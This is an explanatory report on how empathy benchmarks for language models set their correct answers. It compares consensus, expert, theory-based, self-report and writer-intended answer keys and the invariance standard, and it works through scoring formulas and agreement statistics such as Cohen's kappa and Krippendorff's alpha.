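# Subjective ground truth in empathy benchmarks, and invariance across similar situations as a standard

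## What empathy benchmarks measure and why their correct answers are disputed

An empathy benchmark is a standard test of how well a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, understands people's feelings and responds to them. It consists of a set of items, each describing a person in some situation, and a rule for scoring the model's answers. Parks, Atluru and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why We Need a New Framework for Emotional Intelligence in AI* that the output is often a single number or a leaderboard rank, which can influence whether a conversational system is considered safe enough to release. Many of these tests are labelled "emotional intelligence", a broader term from psychology that also covers managing emotions, including one's own. Interest in the tests is practical, since people already turn to language models for support. Lubrano, Sayed and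 colleagues (2026) cite survey evidence in *AttuneBench* that about 13% of American adolescents and young adults have used them for mental health advice.

The experiencer is the person whose feelings the model has to work out. Most of the trouble with these benchmarks comes from having to decide what the experiencer feels before grading the model's answers.

### One situation in three formats

Suppose Maya and her closest friend at work apply for the same promotion, and the friend gets it. That evening Maya takes the friend out to dinner and insists on paying.

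In the simplest item built on this story, the model chooses Maya's emotion from a list: happy for her friend, envious, hurt or relieved. *EmoBench* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2024) has 200 questions of this kind, in which the model must also pick the emotion's cause. In one of them, Susan cries because she has finally received a job offer, and her mother walks in and runs to embrace her. Models tended to answer that the mother feels delight. Sabour and colleagues count this as a mistake because the mother has just walked in and does not know about the offer.

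A finer-grained item has the model rate how strongly Maya feels each emotion. Paech (2023), in *EQ-Bench*, uses a scale from 0 to 10 for four emotions of a character in a dialogue. The scoring procedure rescales the four ratings so that they add up to 10, sums their distances from a reference answer that Paech chose, and subtracts that sum from 10. A perfect match earns 10, and random answers should average about 0. Here is the same calculation for Maya, with invented numbers and two item writers who read her differently:

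| Emotion | Model's rating | Rescaled | Writer A's reference | Writer B's reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy for her friend | 8 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Envious | 4 | 2.5 | 5 | 3 |
| Hurt | 4 | 2.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Relieved | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Against writer A, the model scores 10 − (2 + 2.5 + 0.5 + 0) = 5. Against writer B, the same answer scores 10 − (0 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0) = 9. Nothing in the story shows which writer is right about Maya. Paech expected differences in interpretation to account for more of the variation in scores as models improved, and models have improved. Sabour and colleagues found in 2024 that GPT-4 scored below the average of their human participants. In *Heartificial Intelligence* (2025), its successor GPT-4o scored above typical human levels on an established psychological test of emotional understanding. The two studies used different tests, so their results are not exactly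 comparable.

In the remaining format, Maya tells the model about her evening and the model writes back. The dataset in *Towards Empathetic Open-domain Conversation Models* (2018) uses this format. One crowd worker describes a situation tied to a given emotion word, then chats about it with a second worker, the listener, who sees neither the word nor the description. The model being tested takes the listener's place. No single reply is correct, but evaluators can still use the hidden emotion word to judge whether the listener understood.

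A model's rank can differ widely between formats. In *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave nine models recognition questions and open conversations, and ranked the conversations by head-to-head comparison. On the English items, GPT-5 came second in recognition, with 54% correct, and eighth in conversation. Kimi-K2 came first in conversation but answered 47% of the recognition questions correctly. Lubrano and colleagues likewise found, across 11 models, that skill at naming a user's emotions was largely separate from skill at replying well.

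### Cognitive and affective empathy

Psychologists commonly divide empathy into cognitive empathy, which is understanding what another person feels and why, and affective empathy, which is sharing or matching the feeling. The psychology paper *To empathize with a group or an individual?* uses this division and counts keeping oneself distinct from the other person as part of cognitive empathy. Questions that have the model choose or rate emotions are meant to test cognitive empathy. Affective empathy is harder to test because it depends on an inner state, so tests of it in a model rely on what the model writes, for instance whether the emotional tone of the reply resembles that of Maya's message.

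Affective empathy also depends on cognitive empathy. If a model infers that Maya is delighted and writes a delighted reply, it matches a feeling she may not have. Formánek and Sotolář (2024), in *Quantitative Assessment of Intersectional Empathetic Bias and Understanding*, address this by defining affective empathy as a match with the state the observer *understood*, correctly or not. They treat the appropriateness of the reply as separate from both kinds of empathy.

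In *The Muddy Waters of Modeling Empathy in Language*, Lahnala, Welch and colleagues (2025) compared 18 empathy tasks from nine English-language datasets and found that "empathy" referred to very different things. Some tasks label particular counselling behaviours sentence by sentence. Another, built on condolences from Reddit, draws on a theory with six dimensions along which an observer can appraise someone's situation, but reduces them to a single rating. Training on one task was most likely to help with another when the labels named specific components of empathy. A score for "empathy" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which behaviour was scored.

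### Where the correct answer comes from

Every item in which the model chooses or rates an emotion has a ground truth, the emotional state that the benchmark treats as correct. This ground truth may come from the person who wrote the item, from annotators (people or models other than the experiencer who label the experiencer's feelings), or from the experiencer, as in the conversations of Lubrano and colleagues, where participants marked their own moods turn by turn.

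Sabour and colleagues write that emotions "are not objective" and that people can respond to the same situation very differently. They nonetheless gave each question one correct answer, and they take the agreement of four workers as a sign that the answers are objective. Part of that agreement came from selection, since they used only scenarios that all the annotators had experienced. This is a sensible way to get reliable labels, but it doesn't show how people with different experiences would have answered.

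The correct answer to one item from Lv and colleagues is open to dispute. In it, a senior employee calls a junior colleague's proposal "immature" without offering any specific suggestions, and the junior asks whether the senior has any. The label marked correct is "aversion/dissatisfaction", but most models answered "grievance". Lv and colleagues say the models mistook restrained resistance for passive hurt. That may be true of the character they had in mind, but a junior could well feel aggrieved after a senior dismisses their proposal, and nothing in the exchange as they describe it rules that out.

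### From subjective interpretation to invariance

Formánek and Sotolář draw a more radical conclusion from such cases. They start from an account of cognitive empathy in which an observer simulates a mental state that would explain the other person's behaviour, runs that state through their own cognitive machinery, and attributes the result to the other person. The second step depends on the observer's mind, which experience has shaped. Someone who once lost a promotion to a friend will probably simulate Maya's evening differently from someone who never has.

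A model whose answer differs from the answer key has not necessarily made an error, because its interpretation may be defensible too. The key is also less authoritative, because the item writer constructs the "true state" of an invented person, and this construct may not even reflect how the writer would understand such a person. Formánek and Sotolář conclude that it is difficult, if not impossible, to establish that an interpretation is false. They argue that if interpretation is subjective, evaluation needs another standard.

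The standard they propose assumes that empathetic understanding is invariant across similar situations. Invariance means that a model's output stays the same, in a stated respect, when a stated feature of the input changes. To test for it, they use templates, which are fixed texts with blanks, and fill the blanks with protected attributes. These are traits such as race, religion, age or sexuality, and people normally consider it unfair to treat someone differently because of them. Maya's story becomes a template once it opens with "Maya, who is [religion]". Filling the blank with "Muslim" and then with "Catholic" gives an identity-swapped pair, two items that are otherwise the same. If a model consistently attributes envy to one Maya and generosity to the other, the difference needs a justification, and we can detect it without deciding what Maya really feels.

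Some steps of this argument are more secure than others. Experience plausibly shapes interpretation, but that does not make all interpretations equally valid. A person with a history of betrayal may see envy everywhere and be wrong about Maya. Formánek and Sotolář assert a limit on what an evaluator can establish, which is a weaker claim than that there is nothing to establish.

The assumption of invariance would contradict the premise if it were read as a description of human beings. Formánek and Sotolář themselves note that people feel different levels of empathy towards different social groups, and that models trained on human preferences acquire this tendency. Invariance makes better sense as a norm that a model ought to understand similar people in similar situations equally well. Even then, it tests only consistency, since a model that answers "relieved" for every version of Maya would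 pass.

Perhaps for this reason, the two authors do not give up the answer key altogether. They keep similarity to the "true state" as a guiding principle, and their multiple-choice score credits the option closest to the cause they wrote into the story. They also accept that the assumption may not hold for some groups.

### Three doubts about a label

How much of this to accept depends on what "subjective" means, because the word can refer to at least three doubts that need different solutions.

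Maya may have no determinate feeling. Parks and colleagues describe constructionist theories of emotion, which hold that the brain builds an emotion from a general sense of pleasantness and arousal together with learned concepts, so the same bodily sensation can become "anxiety" in one setting and "excitement" in another. Feelings can still be determinate on this view, since a sensation that someone has categorised as anxiety may simply be anxiety from then on. But someone could also spend an evening without categorising what they feel, and some philosophers think much of emotional life is normally like this. Any single label for such an item would be made up. More annotators would not help, and neither would asking Maya, because her answer would partly determine what she feels instead of reporting it. The benchmark would have to accept a range of answers or test something else, such as what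 Maya would find helpful to hear.

This is separate from doubts about self-report. Schwitzgebel (2008), in *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection*, argues that people make gross errors about their own current experience, including their emotions, even when they reflect at length. On that view, Maya may well have a definite feeling and misreport it. The philosopher Herzberg is more hopeful, and holds that people seem able to judge the type and intensity of their current emotions immediately. Their disagreement affects how far a benchmark builder should trust people's reports of their own feelings.

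Another possibility is that Maya has a definite feeling that the text does not reveal. *EMPA* (Zhang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about support conversations, where text signals states such as stress and trust only weakly. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence consistent with this. In that study, 123 people in the United States labelled the emotions in 729 of their own social media posts, choosing from a list of 27 plus "neutral". Six human annotators and five language models then labelled each post. Their agreement with the people who wrote the posts ranged from 0 to 0.45 on Cohen's kappa, depending on the emotion. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is what chance would produce.

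Lubrano and colleagues report something similar for newer models. Ten of their 11 models scored between 0.133 and 0.141 at predicting the moods that users had marked, measured by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and wrongly added labels. The same models differed clearly in predicting which replies users preferred. Such similar mood scores suggest a limit in the transcripts, though requiring exact matches on 20 partly overlapping mood words would also hold scores down. When the text gives too little evidence of a mood, the experiencer's report can be correct, but it is still unfair to mark a reader down for missing it. Benchmark designers can add context to the item, drop it, or give credit to a model that recognises how little the text shows.

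Finally, annotators may differ in skill. Li and colleagues found that annotators who shared the post writer's age group, gender and race reached an average F1 of 0.32, against 0.28 for those who differed from the writer on at least two of the three. The language models reached 0.40. If the posts contained no useful evidence, no group of readers should do better than another, so some readers were missing what others could see. But the gap between the human groups is small, and even the models' labels were far from the writers' own, which suggests that weak evidence and uneven skill both contributed to disagreement in the same posts. To the extent that skill is the problem, disagreement is ordinary error that better annotators would reduce, and a majority vote can be wrong if most voters lack the relevant experience.

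Disagreement among annotators does not by itself show why a benchmark's answer key is in doubt. In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined GoEmotions, a collection of 58,011 Reddit comments with three to five annotators each. All annotators chose the same emotion for only 13.6% of the comments, and for 6.3% no two annotators shared any label. Inoshita and colleagues treat this disagreement as information about real differences in how people perceive emotion, but it could equally come from careless reading or from comments too short to judge. A benchmark builder can find out more by showing annotators the whole conversation. If they then agree, the comment alone gave them too little information. The case for abandoning the answer key is strongest when they still disagree and no reading is better supported than the others. If some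 annotators are better readers than others, the builder has less reason to abandon the key, because it can be improved.

### The choices a builder faces

The builder first decides whose account of the emotion counts as correct, which fixes the answer key, the rule for which answers earn credit. If the key relies on annotators, they will often disagree, and the builder has to either reduce their votes to a single answer or keep a soft label, the share of annotators who chose each answer. To test for invariance, the builder must also judge which situations are similar enough to compare. The wording of the templates and the attributes that go into them depend on that judgement. Open-ended replies need raters, people or models who score how empathic a reply is, and the builder has to check the raters as well. The builder then measures whether a model's answers change with identity by more than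 chance would produce. Any such change still needs interpreting, because identity sometimes matters to what a person feels. If told that Maya is 63, a model might reasonably find more hurt in that dinner than if told she is 28, since this may have been her last chance at promotion.

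## Choosing whose account of the emotion counts as correct

The correct answer for the story of Maya's dinner could come from Maya, a crowd of readers, a panel of psychologists, a theory of emotion or the writer who invented her. The table shows how the item would be scored under seven rules, with invented results. The top row applies if Maya is a real person telling a true story, and the bottom row if a writer made her up.

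| Who or what sets the key | Invented result | Happy for her friend | Envious | Hurt | Relieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | She reports feeling hurt | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 100 readers, by share of votes | 54, 20, 22 and 4 votes | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| 100 readers, most popular answer only | "Happy" wins | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 experts answering alone, by share of votes | 2, 3, 5 and 0 votes | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0 |
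| A theory of emotion | Losing something to a peer produces envy | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Experts after discussion | Full credit for "hurt", half for "envious" | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| The item writer | Maya secretly dreaded the longer hours | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each of the four answers earns full credit under at least one rule. A model that answers "hurt" scores 1, 0.5, 0.22 or 0, depending only on the answer key.

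### General consensus

Psychologists faced this choice long before anyone tested language models. The best-known case is the Mayer-Salovey-Caruso Emotional Intelligence Test (MSCEIT), which asks people to solve problems such as identifying the emotion in a photographed face or judging how well a strategy would manage someone's feelings. Its developers at first argued that the general public's answers could serve as the scoring key. They reasoned that emotional expressions and language had evolved, so most people should read them correctly. Mayer, Caruso and colleagues (2025) describe in *Measuring emotional intelligence with the MSCEIT 2* how they came to abandon this view.

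*Bias in consensus scoring, with examples from ability emotional intelligence tests* (Barchard and Russell, 2006) compares two common ways to score answers against a norm group, the sample of people whose answers set the standard. Proportion scoring gives each answer a score equal to the share of the norm group that chose it. Mode scoring gives the most popular answer 1 and every other answer 0. A benchmark that treats the annotators' majority vote as the correct answer uses mode scoring, with the annotators as the norm group.

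Mode scoring works against minorities. A group's average score on an item is the share of its members who chose the answer marked correct, so it is highest when that answer is the group's own most common one. If a larger group with a different most common answer determines which answer is correct, the smaller group's average can only stay the same or fall.

Suppose that 80 of the 100 readers in the table are under 40 and 20 are over 50. Of the younger readers, 60% chose "happy for her friend", 20% "envious", 15% "hurt" and 5% "relieved". Of the older readers, 30% chose "happy", 20% "envious" and 50% "hurt", perhaps because more of them have missed a last chance themselves. Under mode scoring, the younger readers average 0.60 and the older readers 0.30, although the older readers would average 0.50 if the key were based only on their own answers. Proportion scoring narrows the gap, with averages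 of 0.40 for the younger readers and 0.31 for the older ones.

Proportion scoring is not inherently biased against small groups. In one of Barchard and Russell's examples, a group scores higher against another group's key (0.375) than against its own (0.344). But when each group agrees within itself and the groups disagree with each other, members of the larger group automatically score higher. Scoring every group against its own norms would prevent this, but it assumes that all groups understand emotions equally well. It would also require about 100 people for each combination of traits, and it may be illegal where the score affects hiring or admission.

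A deeper objection to both rules is that most people can be wrong about an emotion. Fiori, Antonietti and colleagues (2014), in *What Is the Ability Emotional Intelligence Test (MSCEIT) Good for?*, give the example of fake smiles, which few people other than emotion experts can spot. A consensus key would mark the people who spot them as wrong. Proportion scoring also gives easy items the most weight, since the best answer scores 0.95 where 95 of 100 readers agree and only 0.54 for Maya's dinner.

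### Expert consensus

To address the worry about skilled minorities, the MSCEIT's developers asked emotion experts to take the test individually. If 81% of the experts chose an answer, a test-taker who gave the same answer earned 0.81. Mayer and colleagues write that they recommended this expert key for the original test, but Fiori and colleagues report that the developers encouraged general consensus scoring as more reliable.

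In practice, the choice between an expert key and one based on popular opinion made little difference. When Fiori and colleagues scored the same answers with both keys, the scores correlated above 0.90 on 97 of the 141 items and between 0.94 and 0.99 on the test's larger sections. The correlation was negative or close to zero on only 12 items. Experts and ordinary people may simply see the same things in a face or a story. But the two keys had correlated at only 0.26 on the test's predecessor, and Fiori and colleagues suspect that the test's developers raised the agreement by changing the items in ways that somewhat lowered their quality. If the expert key always matches popular opinion, people who see more than most others do can't score higher for it.

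Their own analysis supports that suspicion. They used item response theory, which models the chance of a correct answer from a person's ability, θ, and an item's difficulty, b. In the simplest version, the chance is 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)), which is 50% when ability equals difficulty and about 88% when ability is two units higher. An item is therefore most informative about people whose ability is near its difficulty, since nearly everyone far above that level gets it right.

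Fiori and colleagues scored the answers of 729 French-speaking Belgians, giving 2 points for the answer experts chose most often, 1 for an answer next to it on the five-point scale and 0 for anything else. Most items were too easy. The test was most informative about people more than one standard deviation below the average, while people of average and high ability tended to give the same answers. On 43 of the 50 items about perceiving emotions, the most common response was that the emotion was absent, and this response often earned full marks.

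This analysis estimated each person's ability from answers already scored with the expert key. It can therefore show that the items fit together badly or are too easy, but not whether the key's answers are correct. It does establish a practical problem with giving such a test to language models, because a model that reads emotions well would score near the top, where scores are least informative.

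Barchard and Russell point out that when experts disagree, choosing which experts set the answer key is itself a subjective judgement. If experts' opinions divide along the same lines as the population's, a vote among them also disadvantages whichever group has fewer members on the panel.

### A theory of emotion

A benchmark builder can derive each correct answer from a theory instead of counting votes. The Situational Test of Emotional Understanding uses an appraisal theory, which explains emotions by how a person evaluates an event, for instance whether it blocks a goal and who is responsible. An answer earns credit if it is the emotion the theory predicts for the situation as described.

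Such a key is explicit, and people can check it before anyone takes the test. It does not depend on who sits on a panel, and the same rule can key thousands of items. Mayer and colleagues object that researchers disagree about which theory is best, and that even a good psychological theory fits the evidence imperfectly, so a key based on it will mark some correct answers wrong. Items like Maya's are also difficult because applying the theory requires knowing how she evaluated the event, and the story doesn't say whether she thinks the decision was fair or how much she wanted the job. Whoever applies the theory has to fill those gaps, which brings back the subjective reading that the theory was supposed to replace.

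### Expert discussion with disputed items removed

For the 2025 revision, the MSCEIT 2, Mayer and colleagues adopted what they call veridical scoring, meaning scoring by what is true. Unlike in an expert vote, the experts consult published research, argue about their answers and remove items they cannot settle.

The researchers wrote 159 items based on the literature on emotion. They then recruited eight psychologists, four women and four men, who had doctorates and published work in the area and held posts in Europe, North America, Asia and Australia. Each expert received a manual of 12 to 22 pages for each of the test's four areas and scored every response option 2 for full credit or 0 for no credit, with 1 for partial credit on some items. The experts discussed the answers they disagreed on, and four of them met in person to finish the work. After a pilot study with 523 people, the researchers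 sent eight items back to the panel because they seemed unclear, badly worded or wrongly scored, and the panel had six of them removed.

This procedure is more defensible than a vote because experts can point out plausible readings that others missed, and the panel can appeal to evidence besides its own intuitions. But discussion can also produce agreement for bad reasons, such as deference to a confident colleague. Mayer and colleagues do not compare their key with one from a second panel, which would be the obvious way to test whether it is correct.

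The researchers also changed the key for a reason unrelated to truth. The items based on short videos proved too easy, so the researchers withdrew the partial credit that the panel had granted, and answers that the experts considered partly right were scored as wrong.

#### What goes missing with the disputed items

The researchers cut 76 of the original 159 items, leaving 83 scored items in the final test. Only six of the cuts were due to the panel's judgement. Most of the others were made because the items were weakly related to the overall score, too easy, or surplus to a section that was already long enough. The researchers removed seven more for fairness, after statistically comparing results between women and men and between four racial and ethnic groups.

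Each cut is sensible for a test that ranks individuals, but in a benchmark these filters can remove informative items. An item that ordinary high scorers get wrong and a few unusually perceptive people get right, like the fake smile, will correlate poorly with the rest of the test and look defective. An item that two groups answer differently will look unfair, although it may reflect a real difference in how they interpret the situation. Maya's dinner, on which the ten invented experts split five, three and two, would also be removed unless they reached agreement through discussion.

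The remaining situations have clear answers, so a high score measures how well a model handles clear situations. If half of the situations users bring to a model resemble the disputed items, a score of 90% applies only to the other half. A benchmark builder can limit this gap by keeping the disputed items in a separate set, where a model could earn credit for recognising that several readings are possible.

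High scores are also still less precise than lower ones under the new key. A score of 130 on the MSCEIT 2, where 100 is average, has a 95% margin of error of 14.7 points either way, compared with 8.8 for a score of 85. Dropping disputed items can't be the main cause, since the original test had the same weakness under a different key. Mayer and colleagues suggest that this weakness may be typical of tests about understanding people. They also caution that the test's value outside wealthy Western countries is largely unknown, because their norms come from the United States and Canada.

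### The experiencer's own report

Mayer and colleagues considered asking the person in the situation but rejected the idea. Many questions about emotion, such as which emotions combine to form another, involve no such person, and some people respond in idiosyncratic ways. Research on empathic accuracy, by contrast, defines accuracy as agreement between a perceiver's judgement and the own account of the target, whom this report calls the experiencer.

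*Not As Good as You Think?* (2014) uses a common version of the method. People watch a video of themselves talking and continuously rate how they felt on a nine-point scale from extremely negative to extremely positive. Perceivers then watch the same video and rate how the speaker seems to feel. The researchers average both sets of ratings over two-second periods and correlate them. In *An Investigation of Behavioural and Self-Reported Cognitive Empathy Deficits in Adolescents* (2021), these correlations averaged 0.62 and ranged from 0.21 to 0.92. Male and female perceivers did about equally well, but both did better on videos of men (about 0.67) than on videos of women (about 0.54). Scores can evidently depend a good deal on which people a builder recruits as experiencers.

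Constant errors don't affect a correlation, so a perceiver who rates every moment two points too negative can still score a perfect 1. Ratings on a single scale from negative to positive also can't show whether the perceiver has mistaken sadness for anger.

#### The Emotional Accuracy Test

The Emotional Accuracy Test deals with both problems. *How Well Can We Assess Our Ability to Understand Others' Feelings?* (2019) introduced an early version. Women in their early twenties spoke for two to three minutes about events such as a parent's illness or signs that a partner was cheating. Each then watched her own recording and rated how strongly she had felt each of ten emotions, from 0 to 6. Perceivers use the same ten scales to rate what they think she felt.

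For each video, the scorer takes the absolute difference between the two ratings of each emotion and adds up the ten differences. The test score is the average of these sums over all videos, with a minus sign:

score = −(1/V) × Σ over V videos of Σ over 10 emotions of |perceiver's rating − target's rating|

A perceiver who matches the target's ratings exactly scores 0, and the worst possible score is −60. Suppose a target reports sadness 5, disappointment 4, worry 2 and nothing else. A perceiver who answers sadness 3, disappointment 5, worry 2 and anger 2 is off by 2 + 1 + 0 + 2 and scores −5 on that video. A perceiver who enters 0 for every emotion scores −11, which may look respectable next to −60. A benchmark builder who uses this formula should therefore publish the score for the all-zero answer.

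In *Stable Across Time and Targets?*, Israelashvili (2026) checked whether people's scores hold steady when they take the test twice. In one study, 27 people judged the same four videos about 25 days apart, and their two scores correlated at 0.58 (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.79). In another, 62 students judged different sets of videos about 17 days apart, and the correlation was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.80). Students who did relatively well on one set of videos thus tended to do relatively well on the other.

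The scores themselves were less stable. The average rose from −23.33 to −18.97 between the two sets of videos, and a coefficient that measures agreement in scores, not just in their order, was only 0.52. The sets differed in their targets and in the number of scored videos (three versus four), so the cause of the rise is unknown. Some of the stability may come from habits in using the scale. After Israelashvili adjusted for how high each person's ratings generally were, the correlation in the second study fell from 0.69 to 0.49, although this adjustment may also have removed some real skill. Benchmarks should therefore compare models only on the same experiencers, and on more than four of them.

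These retests covered only the perceivers. No target rated her own video a second time, so the retests don't show whether the answer key would have stayed the same.

#### Readers against writers

Only the self-report key lets a researcher measure how far outside observers are from the person concerned. Li and colleagues measured this for 729 social media posts. Participants aged 18 to 59 submitted screenshots of their posts from the past year and ticked every emotion that each post expressed. Of the posts with any emotion, 38% had one label and 22% had four or more. Each post had six human annotators. Three were in-group, matching the person who posted in age group, gender and race, and three were out-group, differing on two or all three traits. The five models were GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all of which newer models have since replaced.

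In the table, precision is the share of a reader's labels that the author also chose, and recall is the share of the author's labels that the reader found. F1 combines the two. The researchers calculated each figure for every emotion and then averaged the results.

| Readers | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 after merging 28 labels into 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-group annotators | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
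| Out-group annotators | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| Language models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.54 |

Some of the disagreement is over fine distinctions, such as joy versus excitement, since merging the labels raises every score. Much of the disagreement remains after merging, so readers also chose emotions quite unlike the author's.

The models' lead comes entirely from recall. Their labels were no more likely to be right than those of in-group annotators, but they found more of the author's emotions. Li and colleagues note that the models tended to select more labels than the authors had, which weakens the case that the models were better at reading emotions. A scoring rule that penalized wrong labels more heavily could reverse the order.

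Majority voting lowered the out-group's agreement with the author. For the median post, the emotions that most out-group annotators agreed on included none of those the author had chosen, giving a median F1 of 0. The in-group's median was 0.29, a statistically significant difference. Individual annotators in the two groups scored much closer together, with averages of 0.28 and 0.30. Telling the models the author's age, gender and race changed their labels slightly but left their median F1 at 0.4.

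The posts with the worst agreement show several causes. One author wrote "Introducing Toki!:) He's a ringneck dove" and reported feeling love, excitement and optimism, but the words barely reveal those emotions. Many other posts were Reddit comments that the annotators saw without the surrounding discussion. Some authors chose "neutral" for posts full of emotional language.

The models agreed with one another more than the human annotators did. A benchmark builder who replaces human annotators with a panel of models may therefore get an answer key that looks more reliable but is still far from what the writers reported.

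Customer service shows a similar gap. For *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz*, Labat, Demeester and Hoste (2025) had 179 people chat with what they believed was an automated agent, while a hidden human operator steered the conversation towards a good or bad ending. Participants' own labels differed notably from those of outside annotators, and came closest for neutral, gratitude and anger. Agreement with self-report depends on the setting as well as the reader, since neutral was among the hardest labels to match in the social media study. The difference is probably because neutral messages dominate customer service, so a reader who chooses "neutral" when in doubt will usually be right.

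#### Labels from live conversations

Lubrano and colleagues had people report their emotions closer to when they felt them. Eleven American adults held 200 conversations with chatbots on randomly assigned topics such as debt, siblings or dating. Whenever their mood shifted, they could tag it with one of 20 words from a standard mood questionnaire and an intensity from 1 to 7, and they reviewed the tags in the same session.

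Some of the words, such as "jittery" and "nervous", are close in meaning, so one of the scores gives partial credit. It places each word on two dimensions, pleasantness and arousal, and gives less credit the further the model's word is from the participant's, down to zero for the most distant pair. Even with partial credit, the 11 models scored only between 0.227 and 0.278.

A small human baseline suggests that the task is hard for humans as well as models. Three annotators predicted the participants' labels for seven conversations. Their F1 on moods ranged from 0.168 to 0.192, a little above the best model's 0.141, although the models were scored on all 200 conversations. The annotators correctly identified which of two replies a participant preferred between 50% and 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Seven conversations are far too few to establish a human ceiling, but these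 scores make a target of 100% look unreasonable.

The key also comes from only 11 people, and three of them supplied 128 of the 200 conversations, so a model's score largely measures how well it identifies those three people's emotions. With partial credit, models averaged 0.310 for participants without a mental health diagnosis and 0.202 for those with one, and all 11 models showed the gap. Lubrano and colleagues think the mood questionnaire may be less suited to how the second group expresses emotion. If so, some of the models' apparent errors are due to the questionnaire.

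### How reliable is self-report?

Schwitzgebel argues that people can be badly wrong about their current feelings, but this is hard to test because there is no better record to check them against. Li and colleagues ran into this problem when two of them looked for author labels that the post could not reasonably justify. They flagged 9.2% of the labels as spurious but kept them, because such a label may still be true to what the author felt. Keeping them was consistent, since deleting the labels that seemed wrong would have made the researchers' own reading the standard for correctness.

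Repeatability is easier to check, but few builders check it. One of the three annotators in the human baseline happened to be a participant in one of the seven conversations. Weeks later, this person reproduced 80.5% of their own yes-or-no judgements about what they wanted from the chatbot, somewhat better than their 73.4% for other participants. They matched their own earlier preference between two replies 60% of the time, and other participants' preferences 63.6% of the time. This is one person and one conversation, and the answers concern replies rather than moods, but it shows why builders should ask some experiencers to label their material twice. The experiencers' agreement with themselves gives a rough upper limit on what a model can be expected to achieve.

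The wording and timing of the question matter as much as whether people answer honestly. Li and colleagues asked people which emotions their own posts *expressed*, up to a year after they had written them. Someone who felt miserable but wrote a cheerful post could correctly tick "joy". Targets in the Emotional Accuracy Test report what they felt while telling their story, which may differ from what they felt during the events. In Lubrano and colleagues' study, some participants described past events as if they were happening now, and others may have held back on sensitive topics.

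People can also report only the feelings listed on the form. The 20 mood words used in those conversations include "upset", "hostile" and "proud", but not "envious", "hurt" or "relieved". Maya would have to describe her evening in other words before anyone could compare a model's answer with hers. The ten emotions in the Emotional Accuracy Test don't include happiness or relief.

Despite all this, self-report is the best available answer key when a system will talk to people about their own lives, because they bear the consequences of being misread and are the ones who can say when it has happened. The choice of key can decide which system looks better. Suppose one model answers "happy for her friend" and another answers "hurt". The first scores higher against the readers' votes in the opening table, 0.54 to 0.22, but the second scores higher against Maya's report, 1 to 0. Where both kinds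 of label exist, a builder can score models against each and see whether the ranking changes.

### The item writer's intention

Fictional characters cannot report what they feel, so many benchmarks treat the emotion the writer had in mind as correct. Sometimes the writer starts from a given emotion word, as in the dataset of empathetic conversations. In other cases, the writer sets the answer after reading the finished story, as Paech did for *EQ-Bench*.

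This key takes little work to produce, and it lets the builder control how often each emotion occurs. A writer also arguably has an authority over a fictional character that no reader has, but only over what the writer put on the page. In the opening table, the writer knows that Maya dreaded the longer hours but leaves this out of the story. Four readers in 100 choose "relieved", and a model that also chooses it has probably made a lucky guess. A simple check is to hide the intended answer from a group of readers and count how many infer it. If few do, the writer should add the missing fact or drop the item. However, this check lets consensus decide which of the writer's intentions survive, and subtle ones will tend to fail.

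Tests of invariance depend heavily on this key. No one can report their own feelings for both halves of an identity-swapped pair. A Muslim woman and a Catholic woman who had each taken a friend out to such a dinner could both say how they felt, but they would differ in much besides religion. A writer can assign the same feeling to both versions of Maya, as in a template with one intended answer, but the writer has then already decided that her religion makes no difference to what she feels.

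## Scoring answers when annotators disagree

When nobody can ask the person who had the experience, most benchmarks rely on annotators. A benchmark's builder has to find out how much the annotators disagree and why, and decide how much credit to give a model for an answer that only some of them gave.

### Measuring disagreement

The simplest measure of inter-rater agreement is the share of items on which two annotators choose the same label. This overstates agreement, because two people who label at random will sometimes match, and they will match often if both favour the same label. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance:

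κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed share of matches. Pₑ is the share to expect if both annotators kept their usual habits but ignored the text. Suppose Ana and Ben each decide whether 100 messages express sadness:

| | Ben: sad | Ben: not sad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: sad | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Ana: not sad | 22 | 58 | 80 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

Ana and Ben match on 18 + 58 = 76 messages, so Pₒ is 0.76. Ana answers "sad" 20% of the time and Ben 40%. By chance, both would answer "sad" on 0.2 × 0.4 = 8% of messages and "not sad" on 0.8 × 0.6 = 48%, so Pₑ is 0.56. Kappa is therefore 0.20 / 0.44 = 0.45, much lower than the raw agreement of 0.76.

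Kappa compares two annotators at a time. Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of them, copes with items that some annotators skipped, and can treat some disagreements as worse than others:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. With plain labels, two different answers count as 1 and two identical answers count as 0. With intensity ratings, the builder can use the squared difference, so ratings of 3 and 4 count as 1, and ratings of 3 and 9 count as 36.

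*Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to these statistics, equates alpha with kappa when two annotators label every item. This is only approximately true, because alpha pools everyone's labels before estimating chance. Ana and Ben's pool contains 60 "sad" and 140 "not sad" labels, and two labels drawn from it differ with probability 2 × 60 × 140 / (200 × 199) = 0.422. Alpha is then 1 − 0.24 / 0.422 = 0.43. Kappa is slightly higher because it estimates chance agreement from each annotator's own label rates, and Ben's greater readiness to choose "sad" lowers that estimate. Alpha is the better choice for a builder who wants such differences to lower the agreement score.

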